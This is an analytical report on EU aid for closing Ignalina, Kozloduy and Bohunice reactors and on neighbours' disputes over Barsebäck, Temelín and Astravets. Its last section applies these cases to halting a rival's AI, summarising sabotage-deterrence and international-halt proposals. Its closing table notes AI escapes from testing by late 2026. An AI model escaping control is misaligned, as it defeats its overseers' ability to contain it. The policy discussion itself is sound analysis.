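The number of operating years lost to early closure is disputed. The European Court of Auditors' *EU financial assistance for the decommissioning of nuclear plants* (2011) compares the closing dates with the reactors' design lives. By that measure, the two Ignalina units lost a combined 17 years, Kozloduy's four units 15 and Bohunice's two units four. The loss was much larger if the owners would have extended the reactors' lives, as Russia did at Kola. At Ignalina it could have been smaller, because the fuel channels were wearing out.

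In the accession treaties, the EU promised help with dismantling and with the energy supply. From 2014 it limited the special programmes to dismantling, and energy projects had to apply to the EU's ordinary regional funds. It never promised to replace lost export earnings. It paid wages for staff who kept the closed reactors safe or worked on dismantling them, and the auditors put this support at €346 million by 2016. The European Parliament later described the EU's promise more broadly, as also including help with the social and economic effects of closure.

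The table shows the aid and the estimated cost of dismantling, in millions of euros. The figures come from the auditors' two reports.

| | Ignalina | Kozloduy 1–4 | Bohunice V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aid, 1999–2006 | 530 | 340 | 201 |
| EU aid, 2007–2013 | 837 | 510 | 423 |
| EU aid, 2014–2020 | 451 | 293 | 225 |
| Total EU aid to 2020 | 1,818 | 1,143 | 849 |
| Dismantling cost, 2010 estimate | 2,019 | 1,118 | 950 |
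| Dismantling cost, 2015 estimate | 3,376 | 1,107 | 1,239 |
| EU money for dismantling | 1,553 | 731 | 671 |
| National money for dismantling | 262 | 348 | 476 |
| Still unfunded in 2015 | 1,561 | 28 | 92 |

These estimates leave out the cost of final disposal of spent fuel, which stays dangerous for thousands of years and needs a repository deep underground. Including it would roughly double the total of €5.7 billion. The EU has always treated disposal as each country's own responsibility. In 2016 Lithuanian and Bulgarian officials told the auditors that they would prefer to share a repository with other countries, and Slovakia was considering this too. But all three had laws against importing other countries' radioactive waste for disposal.

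### What Lithuania lost and received

In 2002 Lithuania's chief negotiator expected closure to cost another €3 billion, but by 2015 the estimate for dismantling alone was higher. EU aid will reach €2.2 billion by the end of 2027, including €1.9 billion for dismantling, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation* (2025). The EU will therefore have paid a large part of the cost expected in 2002, but a much smaller part of the actual cost.

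Electricity prices rose by about 30% after Unit 2 closed at the end of 2009, and Lithuania went from exporting electricity to importing it. Unit 2 had made up only a quarter of the country's generating capacity but had met about 70% of its demand. Lithuania's other power stations cost more to run.

The Commission's measure of success is too flattering because it counts generating capacity and leaves out the cost of fuel. In its 2011 reply to the auditors, the Commission calculated that EU aid would replace 44% of the capacity lost in Lithuania, mainly by helping to upgrade a thermal power station that would provide 1,045 megawatts. Lithuanian customers still had to pay for the fuel that the station burned.

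The damage was most concentrated in Visaginas, a remote town near the borders with Latvia and Belarus. The Ignalina plant employed 4,500 people in 2003 and about 1,500 in 2024. At Kozloduy and Bohunice, some workers could move to newer reactors on the same site, but Ignalina had no newer reactors. The plant is still the area's main employer because dismantling it requires workers, though that work will end. The Commission now wants the plant to cut its 2024 workforce by at least a third.

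EU money softened the loss of jobs at Ignalina, and the wages it paid were probably the most useful compensation the town received. In 2015 the plant still had 2,127 staff, a third of them on routine safety work at the closed reactors. No outsider had checked whether it needed so many. The auditors warned that aid meant for dismantling might be supporting employment for its own sake, and recommended that the EU pay only people who worked full-time on dismantling.

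### How much did Bulgaria lose?

The responsible ministry estimated Bulgaria's loss at €575–734 million over 25 years. Critics of the closure gave figures of more than €8 billion and €10 billion.

A 440-megawatt reactor running 80% of the time produces about 3.1 TWh a year, or 46 TWh over the 15 years of design life that Kozloduy lost. A loss of €8 billion on 46 TWh would be over €170 per megawatt-hour, nearly six times the British wholesale price in 2004. To reach €8 billion, critics therefore have to count many years beyond the design life. If Units 3 and 4 had run for another 25 years, they would have produced about 154 TWh, and a loss of €8–10 billion would be €52–65 per megawatt-hour. That is still more than the 2004 British price, even without subtracting what the plant would have spent on fuel, staff and repairs. Electricity prices did rise later, which would increase the loss, and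 a critic could also count wider damage to the economy.

The ministry's figure works out at €23–29 million a year. This is so low that the ministry must have either subtracted the cost of running the reactors or assumed that they would soon have closed anyway.

Total EU aid of €1.14 billion exceeds the ministry's estimate of the loss, but most of it was for dismantling, which Bulgaria would have had to pay for eventually. About €410 million went to the energy supply. If the ministry's estimate excludes dismantling, this €410 million would cover between half and three-quarters of the estimated loss. It would cover about 5% of a loss of €8 billion.

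In the 2009 negotiations, the EU was more willing to pay for nuclear work than for energy projects. Bulgaria's treaty provided aid only until the end of that year, and the Bulgarian government wanted more for 2010–2013. It initially requested €202 million for nuclear work and €494 million for energy projects. The Commission proposed €180 million and €120 million, about nine-tenths of the first request and a quarter of the second. The proposed total matched four more years of aid at the earlier rate of about €75 million a year.

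Bulgaria had a good argument that it was treated unfairly. By then it had received €550 million for four reactors, while Slovakia had received €614 million for two of the same design. The Commission itself used this comparison to justify the extra money for Bulgaria. The gap then narrowed, but by 2020 EU aid still came to about €425 million per reactor in Slovakia and €286 million in Bulgaria, although Bulgaria's reactors had lost more years of operation.

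The Commission also cited a 2007 study it had commissioned from Plejades, which used economic models to compare an early shutdown at Kozloduy with a later one. In the models, early closure raised electricity prices and slightly raised inflation, but it also increased output and employment because Bulgaria would invest sooner in dismantling and new power stations. The study recommended the earlier date.

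That result is weak evidence of whether Bulgaria was better off. Replacing a power station that still works adds to a country's measured output, but the country has spent money to get back something it already had. Plejades acknowledged that much of the investment would go on imports, that raising the money could do harm elsewhere and that the effects near the plant might be serious. It also assumed that Bulgaria would get the same EU aid in both versions, although the aid actually came with early closure.

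### Energy aid that nobody measured

By the end of 2010 the programmes had launched 48 energy projects with €729 million of EU support. The European Court of Auditors examined the energy projects in 2011 and could not establish how much of the damage from closure they had repaired. Neither the Commission nor the bodies that managed the money had assessed the overall effect.

Some projects had only a loose connection with the reactors. In Bulgaria the programme paid for energy-saving work in schools, hospitals and theatres. In Lithuania it supported about a third of some 570 apartment-block renovations. In Slovakia it helped modernise a high-voltage grid that was obsolete and would have needed the work even if Bohunice V1 had stayed open. The Commission replied that the grid needed new transformers because of the shutdown, and that the projects followed each country's energy strategy.

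Insulating schools reduces the need for electricity, so this money was not wasted. But a government could present almost any energy project as a consequence of closure, so it had little reason to choose the projects that replaced the most power. The Commission calculated that the aid would make up for 31% of Bulgaria's lost capacity.

### The quarrel over Ignalina

Money for dismantling caused a more serious dispute. In 2011 the Commission told the auditors that the country where a plant stands is ultimately responsible for dismantling it, and that the EU did not have to cover any shortfall. That November it wrote that it did "not foresee any further extension of financial EU support" after 2020. Around 2012 Lithuania accused the EU of retreating from its promise. The EU complained in response about delays and management at Ignalina, and part of the funding was frozen.

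Each side could find support in the accession treaty. The EU had promised "adequate" further help and agreed to base the amounts on "actual payment needs and absorption capacity". Lithuanian officials told the auditors that the EU would therefore have to cover rising costs. But "absorption capacity" means a country's ability to spend the money properly, and the EU was questioning whether Lithuania could do that.

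EU aid for Ignalina fell from €837 million in 2007–2013 to €451 million in 2014–2020. By the end of 2010, energy projects had received a little over a third of the EU money granted to projects there, so ending their funding explains most of the fall, though probably not all of it. Over the same years, the expected cost of dismantling rose.

The complaints about management were justified. Lithuania needed a new store for the spent fuel before workers could empty the reactors, and by 2015 that project was ten years late. The delay had added more than €61 million in maintenance costs by the end of 2014. A plant for treating solid waste was nine years late, and the EU programme paid €55 million to settle disputes with its contractor. In 2014 planners added 15 tasks they had overlooked, at a cost of €318 million. The expected completion date slipped from 2029 to 2038.

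Lithuania's own dismantling fund, which had received money from the plant until 2009, held only about €4 million at the start of 2016. Earlier governments had spent some of the fund's money on cheaper electricity and heating and on extra benefits for former employees.

Other causes were outside Lithuania's control. Nobody had ever dismantled an RBMK, and the records of Ignalina's construction were poor. The Commission pointed out that delays are common in long, complex and politically sensitive projects.

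The European Court of Auditors also blamed the way the EU had set up the aid. The EU could pay up to the full cost of a project and did not require the recipient to contribute, so a government lost little when work ran late. In 2011 the auditors had concluded that "no one is accountable" for the programmes' overall performance. Kozloduy spent some €30 million on an experimental furnace that melts radioactive waste, when conventional technology would have cost about a fifth as much. By 2015 it had also spent €99 million, a fifth of its EU money for dismantling, on outside experts.

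In 2016 the auditors recommended ending the special programmes after 2020, or continuing them only with a time limit and a proper national contribution. They cited the principle that whoever produces the waste should pay for it. That makes sense for an owner that has run a reactor for its full life and put money aside. It fits Ignalina less well, because the Soviet Union built the plant and left no savings, and the EU then shortened the time Lithuania had to save. However, Lithuania itself spent part of the fund it built up.

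### Dismantling now, and after 2027

The EU kept paying after 2020. The Parliament and the member governments replied to the auditors that closure had been a condition of membership. Lithuania received a further programme for 2021–2027, this time with a fixed national contribution.

By September 2025 workers at Ignalina had moved all the spent fuel out of the reactor buildings and into storage, which removed 99% of the radioactivity from the reactors. They had also begun dismantling the areas above and below the two cores. The cores themselves will be the hardest part, because decades of operation have made their graphite radioactive. France, Spain and Italy, which also closed reactors with graphite cores, have preferred to leave them standing for decades while the radioactivity declines. Lithuania chose to start at once, while people who know the plant are still available.

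Decommissioning is further along at Kozloduy and Bohunice. In 2016 the auditors reported that Bulgaria expected to finish in 2030, five years earlier than it had previously planned, and Slovakia in 2025. According to the European Commission, the radiation hazard at both sites has fallen significantly and all the money needed to complete the work is committed.

The outlook for Ignalina is less certain. Lithuania's government approved the current decommissioning plan in 2020 and is revising it, mainly because designers now know more about how long it will take to dismantle the reactor cores. The Commission reports that delays are emerging and that the schedule and budget for the cores are uncertain. The work will continue beyond 2034.

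In 2025 the Commission proposed another special programme for Ignalina, covering 2028–2034. Its staff had also considered moving the work into the EU's regional funds, but that would have concentrated much of Lithuania's allocation on a single district, and the government could have diverted the money to more popular projects. The other alternative was to stop paying. The staff acknowledged that Lithuania could probably now afford to finish the job itself, but warned that ending the funding might delay the work and could seriously harm the EU's reputation in the country.

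The proposed aid would come with tighter terms. The Commission wants Lithuania to take more responsibility, and thinks making the country bear the risk of delays and overruns would achieve this better than requiring it to pay a minimum share.

### What the money did to the suspicion

The Commission claimed in 2011 that without EU aid the three countries would not have closed their reactors and kept them closed, especially during the gas crisis of early 2009. The claim is plausible, although the Commission was defending its own programme and the treaties were also an obstacle to a restart. Lithuania's former energy minister named the cost of repaying the aid as one reason for complying.

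The EU's payments did not persuade people that its reasons for demanding closure were honest. President Adamkus was still questioning those reasons in December 2008, after nine years of payments. But the aid did change what governments argued about. After the last reactor closed, Lithuania's official complaints to Brussels were mostly about how much the EU owed. This was easier to settle than a dispute about motives because the two sides could compromise on a sum.

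The payments also gave Lithuania a reason to keep voicing its grievance. Its claim to EU money depends on the closure having been a burden that it accepted at the EU's request, so its governments have to repeat this whenever the EU prepares a new budget. The Commission now makes the same argument, justifying payments until 2034 partly on the grounds that Lithuania "had to shut down" the plant because the EU asked.

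## What happened when neighbours demanded closure without membership to offer?

Denmark, Austria and Lithuania each wanted a neighbour to close a nuclear plant or never start it, and none could offer EU membership or large sums of money in return. Only Denmark got the outcome it wanted, and the Swedish government had its own reasons for closing reactors. The Czech Republic and Belarus started their plants despite the objections.

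None of the three plants had the reactor types that Western governments called high-risk. Barsebäck in Sweden had Western-designed reactors. Temelín in the Czech Republic has VVER-1000s, which the EU considered worth upgrading, and Astravets in Belarus has VVER-1200s, a newer Russian model. The neighbours objected mainly to the plants' locations, their owners' behaviour or nuclear power itself.

| Plant | Location | Neighbour's leverage | How the other side explained the demand | Outcome |
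|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barsebäck, Sweden | 20 km from Copenhagen | Persuasion | The government largely accepted it; the plant's owner called the closure discriminatory | Closed in 1999 and 2005 |
| Temelín, Czech Republic | 50 km from Austria | Threat to veto EU entry, activists' border blockades | Populism and anti-Czech feeling | At full capacity since 2003 |
| Astravets, Belarus | About 45 km from Vilnius | Complaints under a UN convention, refusal to buy power | Lithuanian politics | Generating since 2020 |

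### Barsebäck

Barsebäck's two reactors started up in 1975 and 1977 on the Swedish side of the strait between Sweden and Denmark, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*. Denmark has no nuclear power plants, and its parliament ruled them out in 1985. Danish governments pressed for Barsebäck's closure throughout its working life, with little success for two decades. *Fairness across Borders* (Löfstedt, 1996) still described the controversy as escalating.

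The decision to close Barsebäck came from Swedish politics. Swedes voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power gradually, and in 1997 the government announced that the plant's first unit would close in mid-1998 and the second in mid-2001. The owner, Sydkraft, challenged the decision's legality and complained to the European Commission of unreasonable discrimination. It wanted compensation in generating capacity as well as money. Unit 1 stopped on 30 November 1999 under an agreement between Sydkraft and the government, 17 years before the end of its planned life, according to Power Technology.

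Unit 2 closed later than planned. After meeting Denmark's environment and energy minister, Svend Auken, the Swedish industry minister Björn Rosengren said the "ambition" was to close it by 2003 at the latest, Nuclear Engineering International reported. He wanted renewable energy to replace the lost power, and he would accept a delay rather than risk a shortage on a cold winter's day. The reactor ran until May 2005, almost four years past its original closure date.

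Denmark probably had more influence over which reactors Sweden closed than over whether it closed any. Sweden had an older plant at Oskarshamn, where a reactor had been running since 1972, but Baltic Worlds (2011) noted that only Barsebäck had shut down as a consequence of the referendum. The most obvious reason for starting with Barsebäck is that Copenhagen lies across the water. However, the Danes had been asking since the 1970s, and Sweden acted only when its own government wanted to show that the phase-out was real.

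Denmark's close relations with Sweden gave Danish ministers many chances to repeat the request. *To trust or not to trust* (Meyer, 2022) traces the dispute through three phases and examines how existing ties between Danish and Swedish institutions and individuals affected trust. These ties were easy to use, but Denmark had no stronger means of pressure when Sweden postponed the second closure.

Swedes could have suspected a commercial motive, because Denmark, whose power stations burned a lot of coal at the time, might have sold more electricity to southern Sweden once Barsebäck closed. But Denmark had also rejected nuclear power at home, and Sydkraft, which had the most to lose, directed its complaint at the Swedish government.

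Sweden closed Barsebäck by its own decision, so it can also decide to build there again, and Denmark would then have to start persuading it again. By October 2025 local politicians were looking into a new nuclear plant at Barsebäck while the old one was being demolished, according to DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025). A developer, NNE, has since applied for state support for new reactors on the site, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Sweden receives Barsebäck reactor funding bid* reports. World Nuclear News' *Fourth application for Swedish state support for new nuclear* quotes NNE's chief executive as saying that Barsebäck was among the most interesting sites because demand for electricity in the area is so high.

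### Temelín and the Melk agreement

Austrians had also rejected nuclear power at home, voting narrowly in a 1978 referendum against starting up their only nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, 45 kilometres from the Czech border. Temelín began trial operation on 9 October 2000, and Austrian activists responded by blocking roads into the Czech Republic. Times Higher Education's *Eyewitness* (2000) reported blockades at up to 15 crossing points, including a demonstration in which the far-right politician Jörg Haider led children carrying placards.

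The European Commission tried not to take sides. Günter Verheugen, the enlargement commissioner, said the road blocks "do not favour dialogue" but that it was necessary to respect the right to demonstrate, according to Agence Europe's *Verheugen/Kavan meeting clarifies positions on Temelin power station*.

Verheugen then mediated between the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, and the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel. They met in the Austrian town of Melk on 12 December 2000 and reached an agreement after nearly seven hours. According to RFE/RL (2000), the Czechs accepted new safety and environmental studies and an early-warning system, and promised not to begin commercial operation until the studies were complete. In return, the blockades were to end. Austrian officials had warned beforehand that they could stall the Czech Republic's entry into the EU, and this threat may have helped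 Schüssel win the concessions, but he did not obtain closure.

Experts from Austria, the Czech Republic and the Commission spent the first half of 2001 on 29 Austrian concerns. The Commission's staff were there to help the two sides understand each other, not to judge the plant's safety. By the end the experts regarded nine concerns as closed and passed ten to regular meetings between the two countries. The other ten, all major, needed further review, according to the European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001).

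One of those ten concerned the valves on the main steam pipes. In some accidents, water from the reactor's cooling circuit leaks into the steam side of the plant, and the valves then have to handle a mixture of steam and water. Austrian experts feared that valves not properly tested for this could stick open and set off a severe accident with a large release of radioactivity. They wanted extra valves to shut off the pipes. The Czechs replied that manufacturers had tested similar valves and that an American engineering standard allowed them to apply the results to Temelín.

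The two sides also disagreed about pressurized thermal shock, the sudden chilling that can crack a brittle reactor vessel. Austria thought the Czechs should have completed a full analysis before they started the reactor. The Czechs planned to finish it within five years and were meanwhile running the reactor within simplified pressure and temperature limits, which they considered very cautious.

The EU's experts agreed with Austria that some work was unfinished, but they treated it as work to complete while the plant ran. A working party of the EU Council recommended that the Czechs finish demonstrating that the valves were reliable, though it allowed them a flexible timetable. It rated the thermal shock issue as of "low to moderate safety significance".

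On 29 November 2001 the two governments signed a fuller agreement to follow up the Melk talks. It covered an information hotline, early warning, safety, environmental assessment and the free movement of goods, according to the summary in FAOLEX's *Agreement between Austria and the Czech Republic* (2001). The following month the EU provisionally closed the energy chapter of the Czech membership talks, so Austria lost its most convenient opportunity to delay them.

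### Why the veto threat failed

Haider's Freedom Party, the junior partner in Schüssel's government, was not satisfied with the agreement. In January 2002 it launched a petition for a constitutional rule barring Austria from approving Czech membership until Temelín had shut down permanently. "If Temelin is not shut down, then there will be no EU entry," Haider told a party conference, as Naegele (2002) reported for RFE/RL. About 915,000 people signed, or 15.5% of registered voters, with the share exceeding 20% in places near the Czech border.

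Czech leaders attributed the campaign to populism and hostility towards their country. Foreign Minister Jan Kavan said it contained "anti-Czech elements" and insisted that every country could choose how to produce its energy. Zeman called Haider a "populistic, pro-Nazi politician", according to DW's *Austrians, Czechs in Nuclear Feud* (2002).

Some Austrian opponents of nuclear power also distrusted the campaign. The Greens refused to support it, and Vienna's mayor, Michael Häupl, said it was about keeping the Czechs out of the EU. But most of the signers probably did fear the plant. Robert Schuster, an analyst in Prague, told Naegele (2002) that 70% to 80% of them had signed out of fear of Temelín and nuclear power, and that at least 100,000 might have been reacting to Zeman's insults. The Freedom Party's opportunism is poor evidence that Austrian fears were insincere, because a party can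 exploit a fear that voters really have.

Any one member could block a candidate's entry, so Austria's veto was legally as strong as the EU's demand on Lithuania, but Austria was very unlikely to use it. The day after the petition results came out, Schüssel rejected any suggestion of a veto. His People's Party and the opposition were both against the petition, so the Freedom Party had no majority for it in parliament. A veto would also have isolated Austria from its EU partners, which had imposed sanctions on it only two years earlier, when the Freedom Party entered government.

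The rest of the EU did not share Austria's demand. An EU evaluation had found that Temelín's safety would be satisfactory once the Czechs carried out certain recommendations, according to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009). The Czech government could therefore meet the EU's conditions without meeting Austria's, and it had 14 other members to help it resist the pressure. Lithuania had no such allies, because the EU as a whole insisted on closing Ignalina.

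Members with their own nuclear plants also had reason to avoid a precedent. By the Copenhagen summit of December 2002, Schüssel was asking only for the Melk commitments to be included in the Czech accession treaty, where the EU's court could enforce them. He said that Britain, Sweden and Finland refused, according to Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration*. Sweden refused even though it was then partway through closing its own Barsebäck plant, as Denmark had asked.

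Austria had to settle for a joint declaration in which it and the Czech Republic promised to carry out the Melk agreement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected* reported that Czech safety officials were confident there would be no more negotiations over the reactors, but the quarrel continued for years.

### Temelín after accession

In November 2006 the Czech authorities gave Temelín final approval, and the Austrian embassy complained that it had received no advance notice. Austria's parliamentary parties agreed that their government should bring an international lawsuit for breach of the Melk commitments, according to ČTK's *MZV supported the approval of Temelín, rejected the Austrian protest* (2006). The Czech foreign ministry rejected the protest.

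A joint commission of members of both parliaments then met four times in 2007 and 2008. Its experts settled their differences over how to calculate the radiation from a serious accident and over instructions for operators, but only partly settled those over earthquake risk. They also failed to agree on the legal status of the Melk documents, according to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Parliamentary Commission "Temelín" Declares Its Mission Completed* (2008). Austria had wanted to put the commitments into the accession treaty to prevent this kind of dispute.

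Austria's last serious chance of stopping Temelín was a lawsuit. The province of Upper Austria, which owned farmland 60 kilometres from the plant, sued its operator, ČEZ, in a Linz court in 2001. Under Austrian law, a landowner can sue to stop a neighbour's harmful emissions, but can only claim compensation if the neighbour's installation has an official permit. Austria's supreme court held in 2006 that only Austrian permits counted, so an Austrian court could have ordered ČEZ to rebuild Temelín or shut it down, but could not have given such an order to a licensed Austrian factory.

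On 27 October 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that this was discrimination on grounds of nationality. It held that Austria could not justify the discrimination on health grounds, because the Czech permit formed part of the EU's common rules on radiation, which already protected health.

In *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*, Wolf finds the court's reasoning only partly convincing. He doubts that the Austrian rule broke Euratom law, and thinks that even if it did, protecting public health might have justified it. He thinks the case raised a political question about who decides how much protection people get from nuclear radiation. The ruling left neighbouring countries little say in that decision. EU law, which had already stopped Lithuania from keeping Ignalina open, now stopped Austria from getting Temelín closed.

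Austria also used weaker means. While the Czech Republic was still a candidate for membership, the Austrian government barred ČEZ from selling electricity to Austria, but Austria had taken only 2% of the company's exports, according to Daťka's broker's note, *The Austrian government has persuaded the European Commission to put CEZ's Temelin*. Later Austria challenged British state aid for a new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point. In EnvironmentSEE's *Austria makes roundabout attack on Czech nuclear energy*, an anonymous Czech government source called this part of a campaign against Czech nuclear power. Austria has long opposed nuclear power in general, which is enough to explain the challenge without a hidden Czech target.

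Austria now takes part in the environmental assessment of small reactors planned at Temelín. The aim is to minimise harm to Austria, according to the Environment Agency Austria's *Fachstellungnahme Neue Kernkraftanlage SMR am Standort Temelín*. Taking part lets Austria ask questions and criticise the plans, but gives it no right to stop them.

### Astravets

A few years after Ignalina closed, Lithuania was trying to stop a nuclear plant in Belarus. Russia's Rosatom was building two reactors at Astravets, also spelled Ostrovets, close to the Lithuanian border and the capital, Vilnius. Belarus considered the plant safe, as Lithuania had considered Ignalina safe when it complained that outsiders were forcing the closure.

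Lithuania relied first on the Espoo Convention, a UN treaty. It requires a state to study the effects of any planned project that could seriously harm its neighbours, and to inform and consult them. A report of April 2013 found that Belarus had approved the site without meeting the convention's requirements and had not formally consulted Lithuania, according to NucNet's *Belarus nuclear plant in non-compliance with Espoo Convention*. In 2014 the convention's member states declared that Belarus had violated four of the treaty's articles, and asked it to cooperate with Lithuania and have the IAEA assess the site.

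The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties* recorded that the next full meeting, in Minsk in June 2017, ended without a further decision. The environmental group Bankwatch put much of the blame on the EU. Similar findings were pending against Britain over Hinkley Point and against Ukraine over old reactors, and Bankwatch thought the EU's nuclear members did not want to create a precedent. Bankwatch was campaigning for the findings, but its account fits events at Copenhagen in 2002, when members with nuclear plants refused to support Austria.

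The same month, Lithuania's parliament passed a law declaring Astravets unsafe and a threat to national security, the environment and public health. It had already passed a law that spring to keep electricity from such plants out of the Lithuanian market. The reactors were still under construction, and the EU's experts had not yet reviewed them.

That review came in 2018. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the EU had tested how its own reactors would withstand earthquakes and other extreme events, a loss of power or cooling, and a severe accident. Belarus had agreed to carry out the same "stress tests". A team from European nuclear regulators visited Astravets in March and published its report in July. The team's overall verdict was favourable, but it recommended a list of improvements. A second team came in early 2021 to check whether Belarus was making them.

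Lithuania did not repeal its law after the favourable report. Bulgaria had complained that the EU would insist on closing Kozloduy 3 and 4 whatever its inspectors found, and Lithuania was now treating Belarus in much the same way. But a review of the reactors could not settle Lithuania's objections to having a nuclear plant so close to its capital and to a Russian state company building it for an authoritarian neighbour.

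In February 2019 the Espoo states met in Geneva and ruled that Belarus's assessment did not provide enough information to justify the Astravets site, although it mentioned other locations and the criteria for choosing among them, according to Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*. Lithuania welcomed this as "hard proof" that Belarus had broken international law and as support for its refusal to take the electricity, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity produced* (2019). The ruling was about how Belarus had justified the site and consulted its neighbours. It did not establish that the reactors were dangerous, although the article's headline calls the plant "unsafe".

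The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the Espoo Convention contains no test of what counts as "sufficient" information, and that the committee had not explained what was missing or given Belarus a proper chance to reply. The complaint about a vague standard is fair, but a government that puts a nuclear plant near a foreign capital can expect to explain its choice. The convention's members reaffirmed in December 2020 and again in December 2023 that Belarus was in breach, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). By then both reactors were generating electricity. Like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Espoo Convention gives its members no means of closing a plant.

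### Minsk's account of the motive

Belarus's environment ministry blamed Lithuania's "non-constructive politicized position" for the two countries' failure to agree on how to apply the Espoo Convention, according to BelTA's *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention* (2019). Lithuania's motives were partly political, but it did not hide them, since its 2017 law put national security alongside health and the environment.

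Lithuania could also be suspected of a commercial motive, because it had planned a nuclear plant of its own at Visaginas that would have competed with Astravets for the same customers. But Lithuanian voters had rejected that plan in 2012, well before the boycott. Lithuania was importing well over half of its electricity around the time the boycott began, so turning away a nearby supplier was more likely to raise its costs than to earn it a profit. A few Lithuanian power producers may still have gained from higher prices.

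Lithuania stopped buying power from Belarus on 3 November 2020, the day Astravets first supplied electricity to the grid. The boycott was incomplete at first because the Baltic states still shared a network with Russia and Belarus, and Lithuania could not fully separate Belarusian power from the rest. Commercial imports from Russia ended in May 2022. In February 2025 Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia disconnected from the Russian-run system and joined the continental European grid, which also ended the physical flow of electricity from Russia and Belarus.

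The boycott denied Belarus a market, but the country has used the plant's electricity at home, where it has replaced imported power and reduced the heavy dependence on natural gas. Both reactors were operating in late 2025. With the lines cut and the boycott complete, Lithuania had no electricity trade left to withhold and little to offer in exchange for further safety work.

### Timing and inspection

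Austria and Lithuania both had more influence before they acted than afterwards. Austria could no longer hold up the Czech Republic's EU entry once the country had joined, and Lithuania could not offer to buy Belarusian electricity after cutting the connection. Austria got studies, information and a delay from the Melk agreement because Schüssel was willing to accept less than closure. Lithuania committed itself by law to refusing the plant's electricity before the plant was finished, so Belarus had no reason to expect that it would regain access to the Lithuanian market by making the plant safer.

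Inspections settled some arguments between engineers but did little to change political positions. At Temelín the experts closed nine of Austria's concerns within months, and the parliamentary commission later settled more. In a 2010 EU survey that Wolf cites, 74% of Czechs but only 33% of Austrians thought it was possible to run a nuclear plant safely. These figures are not specific to Temelín, and because they cover a single year, they cannot show whether opinions had changed. But they help explain why better valves or more calculations could not satisfy Austria, where most people doubted that any nuclear plant could be safe. Many Danes would likewise have objected to any reactor so close to Copenhagen.

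The reviews were more useful for making the plants safer. The Czechs agreed to further analysis and an early-warning system, and Belarus received a list of improvements and a return visit from the experts. In 2008 the Austrian and Czech parliamentarians agreed that a country has a legitimate interest in the safety of its neighbour's reactors and that each state may choose its own energy policy. Under those principles, a neighbour may ask for inspections and repairs, but the country that owns the plant decides whether to close it.

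## What carries over to a demand that a rival halt a dangerous AI system?

A government that wants a rival's AI system stopped is in much the same position as Lithuania was with Belarus: it has a complaint but no membership to offer in return. News reports up to early December 2026 show no government publicly demanding that another halt a particular AI system. The closest anyone came was in September, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development and, in the same essay, for continued limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

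Chinese officials immediately questioned the motive. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's fears may well be sincere, but his company competes with Chinese developers, and he had combined a request about safety with one that would keep China behind.

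Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the atomic bomb, arms control, the IAEA and the regulation of nuclear plants. It does not mention Ignalina or Kozloduy, so the comparison with the closures is this report's own. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) rejects nuclear models for AI altogether, arguing that they inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for each sector. Hatz answers that a precedent can also be useful as a warning, even if the two technologies are not alike.

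### Proposals for stopping another state's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten sabotage to deter rivals from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A rival that lost control of it would endanger every country, and one that kept control could dominate the rest, so other states would disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it as a last resort. The threat would also give them leverage to demand inspections. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that make these systems hazardous, and because nobody could check that a rival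 had stopped.

This scheme combines safety and competition, two motives that critics of the reactor closures tried to separate. It is as if the EU had claimed a right to shut Ignalina either because the plant might explode or because its electricity was too cheap. A state threatened under this scheme cannot tell whether its rival fears an accident or losing the AI race, and it may be right to suspect both.

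The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, wants a rule that binds both leading powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

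Countries that stayed out of the coalition would face export controls and sanctions, and members could eventually disrupt their projects. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would similarly require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against such work in non-member states. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia at least signed the treaties that closed their reactors, whereas a country outside the coalition would have to obey a rule it had never accepted.

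### Which features of the reactor demands exist for AI?

| Reactor demands | AI counterpart | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A known accident in the same design | A disaster caused by an AI that escaped control | Escapes from testing, but no disaster |
| Fixed sites open to foreign inspectors | Data centres and the chips inside them | The sites exist, but the US and China have no agreed inspections |
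| Reactor types sorted by danger | Limits based on training or on tested abilities | Proposals only |
| Money for repairs and closure | Payment for safety work and lost income | No known offer |
| EU membership | Access to advanced chips | The US kept export controls out of the talks |

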